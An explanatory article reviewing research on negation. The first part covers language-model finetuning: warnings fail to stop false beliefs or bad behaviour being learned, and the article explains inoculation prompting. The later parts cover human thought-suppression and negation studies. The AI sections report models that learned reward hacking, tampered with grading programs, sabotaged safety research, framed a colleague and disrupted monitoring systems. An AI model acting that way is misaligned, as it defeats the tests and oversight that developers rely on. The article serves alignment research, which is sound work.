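| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Finetuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
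| Finetuning on the same documents without warnings | 92.4% |

The warnings prevented only about 4% of the rise in belief. The model could evidently interpret them, since it mostly rejected the claims when the same documents appeared in its prompt. Belief rose to a similar level even when a denial came immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen model also learned claims despite the warnings.

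The form of the negation mattered far more than the amount. When the documents also gave the true version of events, such as Noah Lyles winning the race, belief in the false claims still reached 39.9%. When the negation was part of the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief was 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other. This is likely because a separate warning leaves the sentence "Sheeran won" intact for the model to learn, whereas "did not win" makes the denial part of what it learns.

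The 7% belief rate came from documents stating that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, is not a dentist. The finetuned model denied that Holloway was a dentist in open answers but still tended to write "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. Mayne and colleagues then excluded words about dentistry from the loss, and the belief rate fell to 1.6%. Training on repeated denials had linked Holloway with dentistry, which looks like priming stored in the model's weights.

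Mayne and colleagues tried four other labels on the smaller Qwen model, including calling the claims fiction and giving them a 3% chance of being true. Belief still rose from 12.0% to above 97% with each label.

### Why the warnings fail

Mayne and colleagues attribute the effect to an inductive bias, a tendency of training to settle on one solution when several fit the data. They argue that finetuning favours a solution in which the claim is true, although a model could also learn to predict the documents and still deny the claim in conversation.

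They tested this with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they finetuned a model on the documents with repeated denials and on 150 questions whose answers didn't endorse the claim. The model learned to predict the documents without asserting the claim, and its average loss on new documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12. Finetuning without the questions gave the same loss, so disbelieving the claim didn't make the model worse at predicting the documents. In the second phase, they removed the questions and continued finetuning on the documents, and the model's belief in the claim rose quickly.

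This is good evidence that a disbelieving solution exists and that ordinary finetuning moves away from it. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain where the bias comes from. A short experiment they left out of the paper offers a clue. They put a paragraph describing the claim into the user's message, excluded that paragraph from the loss, and trained the model to produce the documents as before. The model did not come to believe the claim at all. One explanation is that the model could predict the story from the paragraph, so reducing the loss depended less on storing the story in its weights.

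### Objections and a small replication

Online critics of the paper objected that if models ignored such labels throughout their training, they should believe Harry Potter is real. This objection does show that the result can't describe everything models learn. But models also read many documents that plainly treat Harry Potter as a character in books, and these may teach them that he is fictional even if a label cannot. One of the researchers recalled an unpublished test in which half the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence. Belief in the more egregious claims ended near 0%.

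Retracted scientific papers would be a natural test, because a retraction notice resembles the warnings in the experiment. In rough early trials, the researchers found cases where a model repeated a retracted finding when asked about the subject but mentioned the retraction when asked about the study. However, the model might have learned the finding from copies that predated the retraction.

The training method could also exaggerate the effect. The experiments trained a small set of added weights on documents about a single claim, whereas a model's original training changes all the weights and mixes many subjects. Changing the number of added weights made little difference, but nobody has run the experiment at the scale of original training. Vladimir Ivanov points out in an online comment that the version with repeated denials had a weaker effect after fewer training steps.

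The models learned "Sheeran did not win" correctly. Some readers thought the models might be reasoning sensibly, since a long, emphatic denial can suggest there is something to deny, but that reasoning would apply equally to this statement.

A small follow-up experiment varied who made the denial. A bare statement that the document was false had little effect, while attributing the story to a known fiction author or having a credible expert deny it reduced belief considerably. This seemed to show that models respond to the kinds of denial that are common in their training data. However, the experiment used only one claim, and its author later agreed that differences in phrasing explained much of the result. Any mention of athletics or medals in the denial made a large difference, so the model may have learned only to disbelieve that one story.

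### Conduct labelled as wrong

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a warning can stop a model from learning bad behaviour. They wrote conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, put a warning such as "The model should not produce responses like this" at the start, and finetuned models on them. Qwen3-30B-A3B became misaligned, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways its developers didn't intend. They call the rates of misalignment comparable to those after training without the warnings. The effect was strongest on questions similar to the training conversations, and some other models didn't show it.

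Ivanov interprets the same results as showing a weaker effect, with roughly 20% to 80% of the bad behaviour remaining despite the warnings. If so, the warnings helped somewhat, unlike most of those attached to false facts. But a developer who included such conversations as examples of what to avoid would still have taught the model some of the bad behaviour.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

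Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach. Developers who have to train on flawed examples add an instruction that asks for the flaw, then remove the instruction when people use the model. Two teams published the idea in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the finished model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

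Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. For example, a model finetuned to write insecure code may start to praise Nazis. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the unrelated bad behaviour, but the models still wrote insecure code when prompted without that sentence.

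Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They finetuned a small Qwen model entirely on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. Some of the training prompts told the model to write code that would pass the visible test and fail on anything else. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. All four worked better than training normally and then asking for a general solution when using the model.

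Tan and colleagues attribute the effect to the prompt making the training answers less surprising. If the prompt asks for Spanish, a Spanish answer is already likely, so the loss is low and training does little to change the model's general behaviour. The model has to understand the instruction. In one experiment, they taught a model to associate the name Alice with capital letters, and a prompt relying on this association inoculated against capitals only after the model had learned it. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested.

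This may also explain why permission can succeed where a warning fails. "You always speak in Spanish" makes Spanish predictable, while "The following is false" does little to make the story predictable. The studies also measure different things. Mayne and colleagues mostly asked about the claim they had trained on, whereas work on emergent misalignment tests whether one kind of bad behaviour spreads to others. That can't fully explain the different results, because inoculation also reduced the trained habits themselves in the tests with Spanish and with hard-coded programs.

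*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for part of the benefit. A model can learn to tie a behaviour to any fixed line in its training prompts, whatever the line says, so the behaviour weakens when the line is removed. But unrelated instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" did much worse in Wichers and colleagues' coding test, so the meaning of the instruction matters too. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026), strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, a larger reduction than with placebo prompts.

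Inoculation can also leave a model that still shows the behaviour when given a cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, the resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without the instruction did so 31% of the time. When the instruction was restored, the inoculated models gave the name nearly every time.

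The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also produced substantial rates of Hitler answers. A ban could trigger the behavior it forbade because its wording resembled the training prompt. Results varied widely between copies of the model. Models trained with a different inoculation prompt responded only to very similar wording.

### Forbidding a behaviour while rewarding it

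These experiments trained models on fixed examples, whereas reinforcement learning, which OpenAI blames for its models' goblins, trains a model on its own answers. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) compared training prompts that permitted reward hacking with ones that discouraged it. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to hack went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the prompt presented hacking as acceptable, they still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned.

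Jose and Stastny reproduced the benefit of permission in Llama-3.3-70B. Models that learned to hack with permission scored about the same on misalignment tests as models that never learned to hack, while models that learned to hack without permission scored higher.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, told four open models which reward hacks were available and asked them not to use any. All four learned to hack anyway under most training settings, because hacking still earned the reward. Most also became more willing to frame a colleague or disrupt a monitoring system, though the increases were inconsistent.

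What a model learns from the same reward depends on the prompt. Hacking is following instructions if the prompt permits it, but if the prompt bans it, the model is rewarded for disobeying. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model may generalise from doing bad things to being a bad model. The argument from surprise supports the same conclusion, because a ban makes the hack less expected, so training has to change the model more.

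In a direct test, Golechha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model once with each of six prompts, some permitting the hack and some forbidding it. The model learned to hack under all six. Misalignment on two tests was highest with inoculation prompts, contrary to Anthropic's result. Single runs of a small model are weak evidence, but they leave it uncertain how much worse a ban is than permission or no instruction.

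A ban may still be useful when generating training data. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) describes a method that generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on them as if the prompts had permitted it. This kept models from learning faults such as tampering with the programs that graded them.

### Writing documents about a model's character

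Developers also train models on documents that describe how the model should behave. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that describing a violation and calling it wrong, the obvious way to explain a rule, may teach the model the violation. The risk is greatest when a document includes a full transcript of bad conduct under a warning, because the model learns to predict every line of the transcript.

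Training a model on documents that call the conduct acceptable doesn't solve the problem either. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then endorsed hacking and defended that view when challenged. But after reinforcement learning taught it to hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Other documents, which linked hacking to an ethical theory the model had not previously associated with hacking, did shape later behaviour as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations more easily than override old ones.

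Developers are therefore safer describing the conduct they want and putting any necessary negation in the same sentence as the act. A model should be less likely to learn to make threats from "The assistant did not threaten the engineer" than from a page of threats marked as unacceptable. The evidence for this wording comes from two factual claims, and the dentist result suggests that a model can keep an association even after it correctly learns the denial.

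## Human experiments on suppressing thoughts

The popular idea that trying not to think of something brings it to mind comes from experiments in which people tried not to think of white bears. Psychologists have since struggled to reproduce parts of the effect. Other experiments, in which people try not to recall words they have learned, suggest that suppression works and weakens the memory.

### The white bear experiment

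In *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider, Carter and White had people say aloud whatever went through their minds for five minutes. One group first had to "try not to think of a white bear" and ring a bell whenever they mentioned or thought of one. For the next five minutes, they had to think about white bears. The other group did the two tasks in the opposite order.

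People in the first group could not keep the bear out of their minds. In experiments of this kind, the thought comes back about once a minute, according to Wegner (2009), in *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing*. More surprisingly, in the second five minutes these people thought about bears more often than the other group had when it started with the same task. Wang and colleagues put the difference at d = 0.57, a little over half a standard deviation, based on 34 people. During the suppression period, people trying to avoid the bear thought of it less than people trying to think of it (d = −0.55).

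Both groups were deliberately thinking about bears when the rebound appeared. The experiment therefore shows that people dwelt on the bear more readily after suppressing the thought, not that the thought returned unintentionally. Many later experiments let everyone think freely in the last phase, which is closer to the popular idea that suppressed thoughts return on their own.

The order of the tasks is another weakness. The first group thought about bears in its second five minutes, while the other group did so in its first, so tiredness or practice at reporting thoughts could have affected the comparison. Clark, Ball and Pape made this objection in 1991, and Wang and colleagues advise caution with every rebound measured this way.

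In a second experiment, Wegner and colleagues told some people to think of a red Volkswagen if the bear came to mind. These people showed less of the later increase than people who had to find their own distractions. The researchers' explanation was that someone avoiding a white bear looks around for other things to think about, such as a lamp or a computer, and comes to link each of them to the bear. When the ban ends, those objects bring the bear back to mind. Someone who always turned to the Volkswagen has only one such link, to an object that isn't in the room.

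### Ironic process theory

Wegner later proposed a broader account, ironic process theory, in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994). The theory divides suppression between two processes. The operating process takes effort and attention to search for thoughts that fit the goal, which for someone avoiding a white bear means thoughts of anything else. The monitoring process searches for the unwanted thought, so that the person can notice a lapse and find a new distraction. It runs without awareness and takes little effort.

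Normally the operating process is stronger than the monitor and fills the mind with other things. But cognitive load, meaning a demanding second task such as remembering a long number, uses up the attention that the operating process needs. The monitor needs hardly any attention, so it keeps searching for white bears, which makes the thought more likely to surface. The theory therefore predicts immediate enhancement under load and mostly successful suppression without it.

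People told to concentrate on a white bear also need a mental process that monitors for failure, but it has to search for any thought other than a white bear. This search is much vaguer than the search for a single unwanted thought during suppression. Wegner used this difference to explain why suppression fails more often than concentration.

The theory's implications for what happens after suppression ends are less obvious. In Niczyporuk's account, the person stops looking for distractions, but the monitor has kept the target easy to bring to mind, so it returns. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the rebound mainly to the reminders that people create while distracting themselves. If they are right, using one good distractor should help, but it would help less if the cause is a monitor that searches for the target throughout suppression.

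Some of the best support for the theory comes from Wegner and Erber's 1992 word-association task, in which people under time pressure blurted out a word more often when they were suppressing it than when they were concentrating on it. In colour-naming tests, people holding a number in mind were slower to name the colour of a word they were trying not to think about, apparently because its meaning had caught their attention.

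In the 2009 review, Wegner expected successful control to be far more common than ironic error. He called ironic effects "often small" and noted that experimenters often need artificial loads to produce them.

### What the meta-analyses found

Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis also titled *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*. They found a small to moderate rebound whose size depended on the target thought and on how researchers measured it. People with clinical diagnoses did not show a larger rebound, though few studies had included them. A 2012 meta-analysis by Magee, Harden and Teachman also found a rebound. Neither meta-analysis found immediate enhancement overall, and in both, people suppressing a thought had it less often than people concentrating on it.

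Wang and colleagues argued that these analyses had not tested the theory fairly, because they hadn't looked separately at studies with cognitive load. Their own meta-analysis covers 31 studies and 83 comparisons. For each comparison between groups, they calculated:

d = (average for suppressors − average for concentrators) ÷ standard deviation

A positive d means the suppressors thought of the target more, or had it more readily in mind. The last column adjusts for a bias in small studies.

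| Effect | Comparisons | Average d | 95% interval | Adjusted d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no load | 35 | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 | −0.53 |
| During suppression, with load | 7 | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 | 0.52 |
| After suppression, no load | 38 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 | −0.08 |
| After suppression, with load | 3 | 0.08 | −0.75 to 0.90 | 1.92 |

Without cognitive load, people clearly had the target thought less while suppressing it than while concentrating on it. With load, they had it more, as the theory predicts. Wang and colleagues also conclude that rebound occurs with or without load, but the estimate under load rests on three comparisons, and its interval is compatible with a large rebound or a large reduction. The adjusted value of 1.92 in that row suggests that three comparisons are too few to adjust.

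### Whether the rebound is real

The average rebound of 0.19 is small, and it may not exist. Journals are more likely to publish a small study if its result is striking, so the published small studies tend to exaggerate. One way to correct for this is to fit a line through the results:

d = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error)²

The standard error shrinks as a study grows, so b₀ estimates what a study of unlimited size would find. Across all rebound comparisons, b₀ was −0.07, not significantly different from zero. Niczyporuk uses this result to argue that the rebound may be an artefact of selective publication. The immediate effects remained after the same correction.

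Wang and colleagues are more cautious about their own correction, because the method works poorly when results vary as much as these do. But their data give other reasons to doubt the rebound. In all four of the largest samples with a rebound measure (87 to 144 people), target thoughts were slightly less frequent after suppression (d between −0.12 and −0.19). Giving large studies much more weight in the average reduces the rebound without load from 0.19 to 0.03. In 46% of all the comparisons, the effect was the opposite of a rebound.

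Three of those four large samples compared people with their own earlier performance, so boredom with the target could have hidden a rebound. The fourth compared separate groups and also showed no rebound. If there is a general rebound, it is probably too small for a typical experiment of 30 or 40 people to detect reliably.

The studies also measured the rebound only briefly, usually for as long as the suppression had lasted, so very little is known about it beyond the first ten minutes. In one longer study in the meta-analysis, people who tried to suppress their own unwanted thoughts for four days reported far more of them during that time than the comparison group did (d = 1.67). That study had only 32 participants and measured immediate enhancement rather than rebound, but it suggests that five-minute white bear experiments may not represent longer struggles with thoughts that matter to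 people.

### How the control group changes the result

Wang and colleagues excluded comparisons with people who could think freely, reasoning that such people have no goal to fail at and so cannot show an ironic effect. The exclusion makes sense for testing the theory, but it leaves unanswered the practical question of whether trying to suppress a thought is better than not trying.

The large negative effect during suppression shows that people respond differently when told to avoid a thought than when told to concentrate on it, but not that they can push the thought below the level it would have reached without any instruction. Niczyporuk says that suppressors also have fewer target thoughts than people who aren't suppressing, but cites Wang and colleagues' analysis among the evidence.

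Load also affects the comparison group, because concentrating takes effort too. People who are holding a number in mind lose track of the thought they are supposed to concentrate on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the ironic effects in the key experiments came both from suppressors thinking of the target more and from concentrators thinking of it less. The average of 0.34 therefore overstates the change that came from suppression alone.

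The rebound has a similar problem. The comparison group has just spent five minutes thinking about white bears and may have run out of thoughts about them. If so, former suppressors would look preoccupied only because the subject was still fresh to them. Comparing suppressors with people who had thought freely would avoid this, provided the experimenter also mentioned the bear to that group.

### Load or the method of measurement

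The reversal under load may instead reflect how researchers measured the target. The seven loaded comparisons come from four papers. In the five positive ones, the researchers measured the target indirectly, for example by how much a word slowed colour naming. In the two negative ones, people reported their own thoughts. Nearly all the studies without load also used self-reports, and the only one that measured the target indirectly during suppression found a strong enhancement (d = 0.99). So the meta-analysis cannot separate the effect of load from the effect of the measure.

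Wang and colleagues suggest that both matter. People may underreport a thought they were told to avoid, which would make the indirect measures more accurate. But an indirect measure may also pick up something other than conscious thoughts. Niczyporuk notes that researchers often don't check whether the two kinds of measure agree, and that when they do check, the expected correlation doesn't always appear.

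Experiments that vary only cognitive load are more convincing. When Wegner and Erber did this, people told to suppress a target had it less in mind than people told to concentrate on it, but adding load reversed the difference. A more recent paper found that load also increases the number of lapses people report, and it gives a different explanation.

### Reactance and other rival explanations

Reactance is the urge to do something because someone has forbidden it. Wegner and colleagues considered and rejected it as an explanation in 1987 because they saw no reason why an order not to think of a bear should provoke more resistance than an order to think of one.

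Wallaert, Ward and Mann (2023), in *Taming the white bear*, tested that assumption. They asked people to make up a password, telling some not to use an asterisk and others to use one. On a scale from 1 to 9, people who couldn't use the asterisk rated the restriction on their freedom to do so at 6.09, against 2.24 for people given no instruction. Requiring the asterisk did not make people feel significantly more restricted in using other characters. An experiment with sweets gave a similar result, so prohibitions do seem to feel more restrictive than commands.

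In the main experiment, 108 students wrote down their thoughts for five minutes and ticked a column each time they thought of a white bear. Half received the standard instruction to try not to think of one. The other half heard the same words followed by "but of course if you need to, feel free". Each student also had to remember a one-digit or nine-digit number. The table shows the average number of ticks.

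| Instruction | One-digit number | Nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| "Try not to think of a white bear" | 3.19 | 6.00 |
| The same, with permission to fail | 2.77 | 3.19 |

Under the standard instruction, the harder memory task nearly doubled the number of lapses. When students had permission to fail, the harder task made no significant difference. Students under the stricter, standard instruction had more reason to hide their lapses, so dishonest reporting would have shrunk the difference between the two instructions rather than created it.

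Wallaert and colleagues conclude that load undermines suppression by leaving people less attention to resist the urge that the prohibition creates. This is plausible, but the permission may also have led people to try less hard. When the researchers checked, they found no difference in reported effort in a sample of 40, but in a sample of 339 the people with permission reported significantly less. These people still reported a fair amount of effort, so they had not simply given up. But the drop in effort is still compatible with Wegner's theory, in which a person who tries less hard might also monitor less and so have fewer lapses.

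The results show that load harms suppression under the usual instruction. But every group was trying to suppress thoughts, so the experiment can't show whether six thoughts of a bear in five minutes is more than people would have had without trying to suppress them.

If reactance is important, laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem, a possibility Wang and colleagues also raise. A stranger's order not to think of a white bear is arbitrary, whereas outside the laboratory people mostly choose which thoughts to suppress. Wallaert and colleagues expect little reactance when the goal is a person's own.

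Förster and Liberman propose a third explanation for the rebound, called inferred motivation. People notice that the bear keeps coming to mind despite their efforts and conclude that they must want to think about it. When the ban ends, they act on that supposed wish. This can't explain the first lapse, because people haven't yet failed to suppress the thought. Förster and Liberman have therefore also suggested that people infer the wish from the instruction itself, since an experimenter would hardly forbid something nobody was going to do.

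Wallaert and colleagues tested this last idea by asking 78 students how strongly the experimenter expected people to want to think of the bear. Ratings were slightly higher for the version with permission, which had led to fewer lapses. The difference was not significant, and the ratings do not support the idea that expectations explain their results. The test did not address the original version of the idea, in which people draw conclusions from their own failures.

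The wording of the original experiment may have encouraged such conclusions. Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, point out that people had to ring the bell "every time" the bear came to mind, which implies that it will. The instructions also did not specify how to avoid the thought. People might try to block it, hum a tune or plan dinner, and these strategies may not work equally well.

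Mamat and colleagues also object that the second task in the load experiments makes people switch back and forth, which interrupts suppression and may bring the abandoned material back into memory. If so, a load that didn't require switching might not interfere with suppression. Nobody has tested this directly, and the objection concerns why load interferes, not whether it does. The article argues for teaching suppression as a therapy, and its first author has run such training.

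### The think/no-think task

Anderson and Green introduced a different experiment in 2001. People first learn several dozen pairs of words, such as "ordeal" and "roach". Then the first words of some pairs appear repeatedly on a screen, one at a time, for a few seconds each. For some of these pairs, people have to recall the second word, and for the others they have to keep it out of mind. The remaining pairs, the baseline, don't appear in this phase. Finally, in a surprise test, people try to recall the second word of every pair.

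People usually remember the suppressed words less well than the baseline words, which they haven't seen since the start. Researchers call this suppression-induced forgetting. People would be expected to remember the suppressed words less well than the ones they had practised, but it is harder to explain without suppression why they also remember them less well than the baseline words.

Some tests use a new cue, such as "insect" and the letter "r" for "roach". If people have forgotten only the link between "ordeal" and "roach", they should still recall "roach" when given the new cue. Studies usually find forgetting on this test too, which suggests that suppression weakens the memory itself, but the effect is less reliable than with the original cue.

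The task also measures whether suppression works while people are attempting it. They report whether the unwanted word came to mind, and these intrusions become less frequent with practice.

*Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression*, a meta-analysis by Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, combined 500 measurements of how much suppressing a memory makes people forget it. According to Niczyporuk, this meta-analysis and an earlier one both found a small to moderate effect in healthy people. The effect grew with the number of suppression attempts. Most of Clark and colleagues' tests for publication bias found none. In other experiments, the effect persisted when people were paid for each word they recalled, so they were probably not just withholding words to please the experimenter. The earlier meta-analysis found no significant forgetting in people with psychological disorders or symptoms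 of them.

### Failed replications

*Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*, by Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues, reports three experiments that didn't reproduce the effect. Wiechert and colleagues published their plan before running an online replication with 150 people. In *Suppression-induced forgetting* (2023), they report an effect of d = 0.03 with the original cues and 0.06 with new ones. The results with the original cues were nearly eight times as likely if there was no effect as under their alternative hypothesis.

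That is a strong null result, but it is one study against hundreds of measurements, and the online format may have made it harder to keep people following the instructions. When the average effect is small to moderate, some experiments are also bound to find nothing. Still, the think/no-think effect is open to doubt, as the white bear rebound is. In May, van Schie (2026) presented a preregistered multisite replication at a psychology convention, in *Controlling Unwanted Memories*, which should give a more dependable estimate.

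Researchers also disagree about what causes the forgetting. In the standard task, people practise recalling some words while suppressing others, and the practised words might crowd out the rest. *Intentional forgetting needs intentional remembering* tested this by removing the words to recall. The 39 people who did the standard task forgot the suppressed words, but the 40 who only suppressed words did not. Groups this small could easily miss an effect, so crowding out is a possible explanation but not an established one.

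*Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up* (Wolsink, Jacob and Merz, 2026) measured how quickly people recalled the words. Practice made recall faster, but suppression didn't make it slower. This is mild evidence against the idea that suppression weakens every memory a little, since weaker memories would probably take longer to recall.

### Blocking a memory or replacing it

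People can keep a word out of mind by blocking it, which researchers call direct suppression, or by thinking of something else. *Opposing Mechanisms Support the Voluntary Forgetting of Unwanted Memories* (Benoit and Anderson, 2012) compared the two while scanning people's brains. Two groups of 18 people learned pairs such as "beach" and "Africa", and then learned a substitute for the second word in some pairs, such as "snorkel" in place of "Africa". When "beach" appeared, one group had to look at it and stop "Africa" from coming to mind, without thinking of anything else. The other group had to think of "snorkel".

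The groups followed their instructions, since the substitution group remembered nearly all of the substitutes at the end and the direct suppression group remembered far fewer. Both groups forgot the unwanted words more often than the baseline words, whether they were tested with the original cues or new ones, and the groups did not differ significantly. Both strategies seem to work, but groups of 18 are too small to show that they work equally well.

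The scans suggest that the strategies work in opposite ways, with direct suppression shutting down recall. In the direct suppression group, activity rose in a region of the right prefrontal cortex, which is involved in controlling thought and action, and fell in the hippocampus, which is needed for recalling events. A statistical model of the connections fitted best when the prefrontal region influenced the hippocampus, and the people who forgot most showed signs of stronger inhibition.

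The substitution group showed no such fall in hippocampal activity, as expected, since they were recalling "snorkel". Instead, two regions in the left prefrontal cortex were more active. Benoit and Anderson think these regions help select one memory over a stronger competitor. However, the difference between the groups was not significant in one of the regions, and several of the tests looked for effects only in the predicted direction. The evidence for two separate systems is therefore suggestive but far from complete.

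Like the red Volkswagen, the substitute in this task gave people a specific alternative, so they didn't have to search for one. The results were good in both experiments, but thinking of the Volkswagen reduced a rebound, while thinking of "snorkel" worked no better than direct suppression.

### Why the two traditions disagree

The white bear and think/no-think results could both be true, because the experiments measure different things. In the white bear experiment, people suppress one thought continuously for minutes, and researchers count how often it occurs. In the think/no-think task, people suppress each of about a dozen words for a few seconds at a time, and researchers later test whether they can remember the words. A person might think about white bears more often after avoiding the thought for five minutes, and also be worse at recalling "roach" after suppressing it many times.

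Naming the target may also affect how well suppression works. The white bear instruction has to mention the bear, and people have to remember what to avoid while avoiding it. In the think/no-think task, only "ordeal" appears on the screen, and nobody mentions "roach" during suppression. Anderson and Huddleston consider naming the target the white bear task's most serious flaw. Niczyporuk disagrees, because people in everyday life usually know which thought they want to avoid, and because people told not to think of the bear do think of it less than the comparison group. Niczyporuk still thinks that leaving the target unnamed might make suppression easier.

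Much of the belief that suppression is harmful comes from outside both traditions. Many studies have found that people with depression, anxiety and other problems score highly on the White Bear Suppression Inventory, a questionnaire Wegner helped design. But some of its questions are about having unwanted thoughts, not suppressing them. When researchers score the two kinds of question separately, the link with psychological problems comes mostly from the questions about having the thoughts. People who have more unwanted thoughts also have more reason to suppress them, so even a link with suppression would not show that suppression is harmful.

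In the one experiment that trained people to suppress their own worries, Mamat and Anderson had participants practise blocking out imagined future events for three days, using a version of the think/no-think task. Afterwards, participants remembered those events less well and found them less upsetting. Their mental health also improved, more so if they had suppressed fears rather than neutral events. Some benefits remained three months later, with no sign of a rebound. However, this is a single study, and people with persistent intrusive thoughts, as in post-traumatic stress disorder, generally find suppression much harder.

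The white bear and think/no-think experiments agree most about what happens during suppression. People mostly manage to think of a target less than they would if they were trying to think of it, though not perfectly, and they improve with practice. In both kinds of experiment, suppression is less effective when people are distracted, and some think/no-think studies report the same for people who are tired or short of sleep. The white bear experiments do not reliably show that a suppressed thought later returns more often than it otherwise would, and the think/no-think experiments suggest that it may become harder to remember.

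## Human experiments on understanding and obeying negation

People have to understand a ban before they can obey it, and psychologists have spent more than sixty years studying how people process the word "not". Adults rarely misunderstand a short negated sentence, so most of these experiments measure delays instead of mistakes. The main dispute is whether someone who reads "The door is not open" must first think of an open door. If so, understanding a ban would always begin with thinking of the forbidden thing.

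### Checking sentences against pictures

In a classic experiment published in 1972, Clark and Chase asked people to judge whether a sentence such as "The star is not above the plus" fit a picture. Psychology Software Tools offers a computer version with 128 trials. Each trial shows one symbol above the other, and people press one key for "true" and another for "false".

Clark and Chase proposed that people check the sentence as if it had no "not" and then reverse the answer. In a simplified form of their model, t is the time for the easiest case, m is the extra time when the picture doesn't match the words "star above plus", and n is the extra time to handle the "not".

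| Sentence | Symbol on top | Correct answer | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The star is above the plus | Star | True | t |
| The star is above the plus | Plus | False | t + m |
| The star is not above the plus | Star | False | t + n |
| The star is not above the plus | Plus | True | t + n + m |

As Cheng explains, the model predicts that the times increase in this order, which requires n to be larger than m. People normally confirm true statements faster than they reject false ones, but the last two rows show the surprising prediction that the true ones take longer when the statements contain "not". Many experiments have found this pattern, though some have found the reverse.

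Tversky (1975), in *Pictorial Encoding of Sentences in Sentence-Picture Comparison*, found that people keep a sentence in mind as words when they see it together with a picture, but turn it into a mental image when the picture comes later. With a gap of five seconds, people took no longer to check negated sentences than positive ones, and they checked true sentences faster than false ones in both cases.

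Mathews and colleagues (1980) let people read each sentence for as long as they liked before seeing the picture. Some read the negated sentences slowly and then checked them as fast as the positive ones. Others read them quickly and showed the pattern in the table. The slow readers had apparently worked out in advance what the picture should look like, so they still spent time on the "not", but before the picture appeared. Checking first and then reversing the answer is therefore one strategy among several, and the task may encourage it.

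### Brain responses to "not"

Recordings of brain activity can show what happens within half a second of reading a word, before the reader presses a key to respond. The N400 is a negative change in voltage at the scalp that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is larger when the word fits the sentence badly, as "socks" does in "He spread the warm bread with socks."

Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, used brain potentials to test whether readers process "not" immediately. People judged sentences such as "A sparrow is a vehicle" and "A sparrow is not a vehicle". The mismatched word "vehicle" produced the larger response in both, although it makes the first false and the second true. Fischler and colleagues concluded that the early response reflected the mismatch between sparrows and vehicles, and that readers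 processed the "not" only afterwards. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* cites later work by Dudschig and colleagues that found the same pattern.

However, hardly anyone needs to point out that a sparrow is not a vehicle. People normally use negation to reject something that somebody might believe, as in "A whale is not a fish". Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that the strangeness of the sentences had caused the result. They had students rate how natural various true negated sentences would sound in conversation, then recorded the N400 in 24 other students who simply read such sentences for meaning.

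One of the natural sentences was "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous". In such sentences, words that made the statement false produced a larger N400 than words that made it true, and the difference was the same with and without the negation. Readers had evidently taken the "not" into account by the time they reached the next important word. The unnatural sentences included "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous", which is true but pointless. In the unnatural sentences, words that made the statement true and words that made it false produced similar responses after a negation.

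This is strong evidence that readers can process "not" without delay, but it doesn't fully explain the 1983 result. In that study, true negated sentences produced a larger response than false ones, whereas the unnatural sentences in the 2008 study produced no clear difference between the two. Nieuwland and Kuperberg suggest that word association had more influence in the 1983 study because "robin" and "bird" are more closely associated than "bulletproof vests" and "safe". They don't rule out that readers sometimes process negation in two stages.

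The natural sentences may also have been easier because readers could guess how they would end. "With proper equipment" suggests that a remark about safety is coming. *Negation and the N400* (Dudschig, 2018) describes negated sentences as becoming as easy as positive ones when their endings are predictable. In that study's own experiments, giving readers extra time after the "not" did not help. This suggests that readers need some idea of the speaker's point more than they need extra time.

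Predictability and naturalness are hard to separate, because readers can usually predict a natural denial. In *Context Effects when Reading Negative and Affirmative Sentences*, Lüdtke and Kaup (2006) found that people read a denial such as "The T-shirt was not dirty" more easily when the preceding short story had strongly suggested that the child's T-shirt would be dirty.

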